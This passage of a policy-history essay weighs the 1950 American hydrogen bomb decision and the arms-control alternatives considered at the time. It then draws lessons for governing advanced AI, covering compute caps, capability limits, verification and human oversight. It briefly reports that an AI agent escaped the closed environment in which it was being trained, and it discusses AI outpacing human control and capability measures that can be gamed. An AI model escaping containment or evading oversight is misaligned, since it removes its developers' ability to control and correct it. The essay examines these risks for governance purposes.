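Acheson's pause would have been harder to verify because it covered laboratory work, possibly with no observers. If he was right that nobody could finish a hydrogen bomb in two years, there would have been no test to detect before the pause ended, so the United States could not have known whether the Russians were complying. Kennan also proposed a promise not to use atomic weapons first, which nobody can check in peacetime. Any new control agreement would have run into the old dispute about inspectors.

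John Ferguson of the Policy Planning Staff raised a different kind of objection to Bush's suggestion. He said that an agreement without inspection would undercut the main American argument at the United Nations, that disclosure and verification had to come first. He had a point about diplomatic consistency, but that argument had produced no agreement in six years.

### What waiting would have cost

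Strauss later claimed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb before starting its own, it might never have had time to catch up. The physicist Herbert York tested this claim in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) by comparing what each country exploded and when. Yields are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) and megatons (millions of tons).

| Date | Country | Yield | Device |
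|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | "Mike", the first true hydrogen device |
| November 1952 | United States | 500 kilotons | "King", a very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | about 400 kilotons | A fission bomb with some fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | "Bravo", a design easily adapted for aircraft |
| 23 November 1955 | Soviet Union | a few megatons | The first Soviet hydrogen bomb of comparable design |

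Bundy repeated the common statement that the Soviet Union was less than a year behind the United States. That figure depends on counting the Soviet device of August 1953 as a hydrogen bomb. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) classes the device as a big boosted fission bomb and puts the gap between corresponding designs at three years.

In York's "worst plausible" case, the United States follows the General Advisory Committee's advice in 1950, but the Soviet Union ignores the example and tests on the same dates as in reality. The Americans start a crash programme only in August 1953, when fallout from the Soviet explosion shows that it was partly thermonuclear. In reality, it took them about 32 months to get from Truman's all-out order of March 1950 to the Mike test. The same interval counted from August 1953 ends in April 1956, about five months after the first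 Soviet hydrogen bomb. York expected the Americans to be quicker, because theoretical work and boosting would have continued and computers had improved greatly, so he put their test between September 1955 and April 1956.

A few months either way would not have mattered much, because building a large number of weapons after a successful prototype usually takes several years, and the United States had the greater production capacity. In the meantime, the United States would have had the King bomb. If the Soviet bomb yielded three megatons, it released six times King's energy but would have destroyed only a little over three times the area. The United States could have made up the difference with more bombs.

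York thought a milder outcome was more likely. Without the Mike test as evidence that a far better design existed, Soviet scientists might not have tested a hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958. He suggested they may also have learned something from Mike's fallout, though later research suggests their equipment was inadequate for this.

York's argument is convincing as history, but Truman could not have used it. Nobody in Washington in January 1950 knew that the Soviet Union would take almost six years, or that it would first test a halfway device, giving more than two years' warning. If Soviet scientists had gone straight to the 1955 bomb, the same 32 months would have put the American reply in mid-1958. The United States would have had to depend on a stockpile of fission bombs, even if a large one, for much longer.

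By the same arithmetic, Acheson's pause looks low-risk. If the United States had stopped all work for two years and the Soviet Union had cheated throughout, the Mike test would have slipped to about November 1954, still a year ahead of the Soviet bomb. A broken test ban would probably also have set the United States back less than York's worst case, since American designers would have kept working on paper.

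Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have survived politically after staying out of the race unilaterally and then watching the Soviet Union win it. He therefore concluded that Truman chose rightly on the issue as presented. But he objected that the issue was "too simple and sharp", because it offered only a choice between giving up the bomb unilaterally and going ahead at full speed. If Truman had first made Moscow an offer, and Stalin had refused it or broken his word, Truman could have built the bomb with a stronger political case.

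A retaliation-only policy would have lost the United States its allies' confidence, even though first use might not have gained much in a war. Holloway describes a military study of May 1949 which found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The emergency war plan approved that December assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet advance, and that the allies would lose Western Europe and have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa. By the planners' reckoning, then, the United States would have lost less by renouncing first use than NSC-68 implied. But Western European governments were counting on the bomb to prevent an invasion, so NSC-68's warning about their reaction still holds.

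### How long an agreement could have lasted

If a pause had begun in January 1950, the Korean War would have started within five months. Even if the pause had survived, it would have ended by January 1952, with Stalin still in power and neither country ready to test. Truman would then have faced the same decision again, this time during a war.

A test ban would have been easy to keep at first, because neither side had a hydrogen bomb to test. It would have become harder to keep in 1951, when American designers found a design they believed in. York thought restraint might have delayed the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in office, who were both more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin. He gave this "much less than an even chance" but thought the possible benefit justified a small risk.

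Events after Stalin's death in March 1953 give that hope only modest support. His successor as premier, Georgi Malenkov, hailed the August 1953 test, then said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". By the Geneva summit of July 1955, the leaders on both sides understood that they could not accept a nuclear war. But Holloway's account suggests that they came to understand this in large part because of the hydrogen bomb tests. If so, a ban that prevented the tests would also have removed one of the main reasons later leaders had for wanting arms control.

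Bundy pointed to the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, which had by the time he wrote lasted almost twenty years without inspectors. The ban shows that two hostile governments can keep such an agreement. By 1963, though, both had hydrogen bombs and could go on testing underground, so neither was giving up the weapon.

Bush's timing looks the best in hindsight. A five-month delay from November 1952 would have put the decision after Eisenhower's inauguration and Stalin's death. Bush could foresee the change of president, but he could not have predicted that Stalin would die. Soviet scientists were also already less than a year from their August 1953 test.

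### Why nobody tried

Of the four proposals, the test ban comes closest to a real missed opportunity. The United States could have verified compliance and would have lost little if the ban failed. The greatest doubt is whether Stalin would have agreed, but there was little risk in asking him. In his essay, Bundy mainly tries to explain why nobody did.

Some of his reasons concern how the government worked. The General Advisory Committee obeyed secrecy rules and left the lobbying to the other side. No record shows that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further, or that Acheson ever studied it. Truman's naval aide, Admiral Robert Dennison, had suggested a working staff that included Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant. The men who did the work instead represented their own agencies, and none of those agencies was responsible for a plan that combined the physics of detection with diplomacy.

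Bundy also blamed personal enmity. He suspected that Oppenheimer's disgust with Teller, Lawrence and Strauss led him to oppose all development, even though a test ban would have allowed the research the three men wanted. Lilienthal distrusted Strauss too much to look for a compromise with him. Above all, Bundy thought, men who had learned to fear the Soviet Union found it a more vivid danger than a weapon nobody yet knew how to make.

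American Heritage says Kennan gave his paper to Acheson on 15 January and that Acheson summarised it for Truman, but Bundy says it reached Acheson too late. Even if American Heritage is right, Truman would have read about first use and international control, but nothing about a test ban.

The events of 1952 suggest that better procedure would not have been enough. That year the idea of a test ban had eminent sponsors, a panel to develop it and a written report on the timing of the test. Nitze objected that the Russians would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that the United States might not always be able to detect tests from a distance. In October Acheson and the new defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. By then the test was weeks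 away, and Bundy thought Acheson was almost certainly right that nobody could stop it.

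## What the episode can show about governing advanced AI

No published work appears to apply Kennan's 1950 memorandum to AI. The closest by title, *Why the Kennan Analogy Is Not a Metaphor* (2026), is a short web essay about the Long Telegram. It borrows Kennan's method of asking what drives an adversary and then choosing a policy that would work across the plausible futures, and applies it to forecasts of AI progress. Online essays about AI also mention the hydrogen bomb race, mostly for general similarities to the present, such as a communist rival, leaking secrets and scarce computing power. Allison (2024) called nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case and pointed readers to what strategists wrote in the first decade after Hiroshima, a period that includes Kennan's memorandum and much else.

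Scholars who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history have mostly used other episodes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works, and its text mentions neither Kennan nor the hydrogen bomb decision. The works on the early years deal mainly with the period before the first atomic test in 1945 or with the Baruch Plan. The closest to Kennan's subject is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other new technologies. By Hatz's account, it found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally look naive or extreme. Kennan was writing near the end of that period. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

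Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even though the technologies differ. The comparison supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, gives examples of what not to do, and makes bold ideas respectable enough to discuss. Hatz also warns that history offers only one case, which cannot be rerun, that the surviving record may be biased, and that AI may change faster than scholars can pick a suitable precedent. The 1950 episode is also difficult to use as a cautionary tale, because nobody made Stalin an offer and so we can't be sure why arms control failed.

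### Three proposals from 2026

In July, Finke (2026) asked in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* how such an agreement should end. Finke assumed that NATO's members and China had capped the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

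On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming shared measures but criticising the one OpenAI had suggested.

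Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

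The comparisons with 1950 that follow are not these people's own, and only a few come from the works Hatz reviewed.

### A rival will build it anyway

Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and people now ask the same about China and advanced AI. Those who think restraint would give China the lead have a better case than the Joint Chiefs had in 1949, at least on timing. If the United States had stopped work on the hydrogen bomb for two years while the Soviet Union cheated throughout, it would probably still have tested first, by a year. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the Chinese would catch up after seven months and lead for the next 17. The United States also had a large stock of fission bombs to fall back on in 1950, and it is hard to say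 what the equivalent would be for AI.

Seventeen months might matter enormously. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* presents the case for a first-mover advantage, which is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might get through any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. But it also warns that the nuclear analogy may exaggerate how quickly the effects would arrive. Chinese companies might also slow down without American models to learn from, much as York thought Soviet designers might have without the Mike test.

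The comparison fails on control, because a hydrogen bomb could not escape the control of the country that built it, while AI developers openly say they are unsure about their own systems. Kaplan cites uncertainty about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, as a reason to keep humans overseeing any AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If that is right, building advanced AI first might be worth much less than building the hydrogen bomb first was in 1952, and a rival would have a reason for restraint that Stalin lacked.

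Whether China's leaders see it that way is uncertain. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* cites tentative evidence that China is concerned about safety, is open to cooperation and has no evident state-led push to overtake the United States. This evidence is thin. The best evidence about Stalin's intentions took decades to come out, and it mostly supported the pessimists.

Even so, the argument about rivals is mainly a reason not to stop alone, as it was in 1950. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. A country outside the agreement could therefore not overtake its members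 before they were free to respond. The notice period does not protect against a member that cheats in secret, and a sceptic can fairly say that a joint limit nobody can check restrains only the side that keeps its word.

### What outsiders can see

A ban on testing hydrogen bombs looked possible in 1952 because aircraft could collect the debris from a test thousands of miles away. Training an AI model leaves no debris, and although the data centres where it happens are large and hard to hide, an observer cannot tell from the building what the chips inside are calculating. Verifying limits on AI is therefore much closer to the problem that made the United Nations plan so intrusive. A data centre that answers customers' questions can also train a more powerful model, just as a power reactor can also make plutonium.

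The works in Hatz's review disagree about how hard it would be to check compliance with an AI treaty. Baker argued in 2023 that it might be no harder than checking the nuclear agreements that worked, provided inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favoured controlling chips, since few companies can supply advanced ones, but pointed out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it, which is not true of a bomb.

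Like the suppression formula of 1947, Finke's cap limits the scale of an activity so that inspectors need not judge the purpose of each site. But the cap would be much less effective, because Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms, whereas Squires and Daniel could rely on large-scale plutonium production requiring a large reactor. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that new laws relied too heavily on the size of training runs just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models.

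OpenAI would rather limit capability itself, or something close to it. It suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers take the probability the model assigned to each successive piece of text, average the negative logarithms to get the "loss", and raise *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of ten means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use this and other measurements to set common limits, and pass each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

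Kaplan objects that the measure covers only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and reward to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies to put more effort into the second stage. They could make their models much more capable without improving perplexity at all, a loophole like the one boosted fission bombs would have left in a test ban. Testing finished models directly is also difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

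Verification looks easier than in 1950 in one respect. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Stalin would never have agreed to such access. But evaluators in an American laboratory cannot report on what a Chinese one is doing, or the reverse, so a treaty would need Chinese companies to admit outside evaluators too.

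### Before the threshold

Bush argued for delaying the Mike test because it would be far easier to give up a weapon nobody had than one that worked. The nearest equivalent in AI is the point at which AI systems build their own successors without human direction. Burnham said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If control is hard to recover after that point, the argument for agreeing on limits beforehand is stronger than Bush's, since governments kept control of their hydrogen bombs.

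The Mike test happened on a particular day, and anyone with the right equipment could detect it, but AI self-improvement happens gradually. Anthropic proposes to track how much of its AI research is done by AI, and that share can rise for years without any one month standing out. Two governments acting in good faith could disagree about whether either had passed an agreed limit. Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what AI systems do. That is sensible, but it requires judgement, whereas a breach of a test ban could have been detected by collecting radioactive debris on filter paper.

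Nuclear agreements came after the frightening events. Holloway's account suggests that leaders learned from the hydrogen bomb tests themselves that they could not accept a nuclear war. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. OpenAI's September pause fits the pattern, since it followed the escape of an AI agent from the closed environment in which the company was training it. A scare may also lead to an agreement on AI, but the people who want to act early are betting that the first really bad one would come too late.

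### What it is for

Kennan wanted the government to decide what atomic weapons were for before deciding how many to have or what kind. The same question applies fairly well to AI. A government that wants superintelligence to overpower its rivals will treat any limit as a loss, while one that mainly wants to avoid being overpowered could do as well under a mutual limit it trusted as with a lead. A government that has not decided which it wants will find it hard to negotiate in good faith. Kennan thought the United States had this difficulty with the United Nations plan.

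OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* begins with a purpose, which is that AI should empower people and leave them in control. Altman and Brockman give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They also call it imperative to go on building smarter AI and note that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Kennan was asking which of these aims gives way when they conflict, and a general statement of purpose doesn't settle that.

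Kennan's retaliation-only policy is hard to apply to AI because AI has so many uses. A government can store bombs and promise to use them only in retaliation, but businesses use AI models every day, and the same capabilities that help a programmer find a security flaw also help an attacker. Kennan's policy also implied a rough number of weapons, enough to make an attack suicidal, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

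Kennan's point about the order of decisions holds up better. On the same day, Truman ordered work on the bomb and a review of what the country needed it for. Finke would set the limit on AI first and use the time to decide when it is safe to go further. The parties would still face a hard negotiation later, because they would have to agree on which dangers they feared, from AI that escapes control to mass unemployment. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a member could leave. If five years of talks failed, governments could be back where they started, and Acheson's two-year pause would probably have ended the same way.

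Rules made in advance also need somebody to apply them. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. Days earlier, the company had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level for cyberattacks. Bilge writes for a group that campaigns for controls on AI, but whatever one thinks of the campaign, a company can rewrite or ignore a limit that it alone enforces.

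### Secrecy and who gets asked

In 1949 even the question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb was secret. The debate about AI is public, and executives at competing companies now answer one another's essays within a week. Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a test ban might have fared better in a public debate, where they could have explained what they meant.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could speed up other AI developers. An official who has to decide on an AI agreement from published material is in something like the position of Kennan, who advised on atomic weapons without knowing how many the United States already had. METR did have safeguards that Kennan lacked. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that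 Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

More access would not settle every question. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Secrecy also doesn't reliably keep a technology from a rival. Ord, in work Hatz reviews, points to Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project and expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can undermine the trust that cooperation needs and harm an organisation's own deliberations. The winter of 1949–50 is a good example of the harm to deliberations.

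### Companies

In 1950 the government controlled the hydrogen bomb, and Truman could decide with one order whether to make it or hold off. Companies such as du Pont built reactors under contract, but none of them could make that decision. Today AI companies make most of the comparable decisions themselves. Prime Minister Burnham objects to this and thinks governments must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

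Private control makes some restraint easier. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models without a treaty or a vote, and a few American companies could agree on common measures long before governments agreed on anything. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at Davos in January that they would favour a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. But each company makes its money from the technology it would be limiting. This is a stronger version of a problem Bundy saw in 1949, when the men preparing Truman's decision represented their own agencies and nobody was responsible for the alternative.

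A company pact also could not bind China, so the question will eventually return to governments. One advantage of Burnham's compact is that it would use a forum to which both the United States and China belong. As described so far, it would oversee how companies develop AI without limiting how capable AI becomes, which should make it easier to sign. But the United Nations plan for atomic energy also had many supporters, and it failed without the Soviet Union's agreement.
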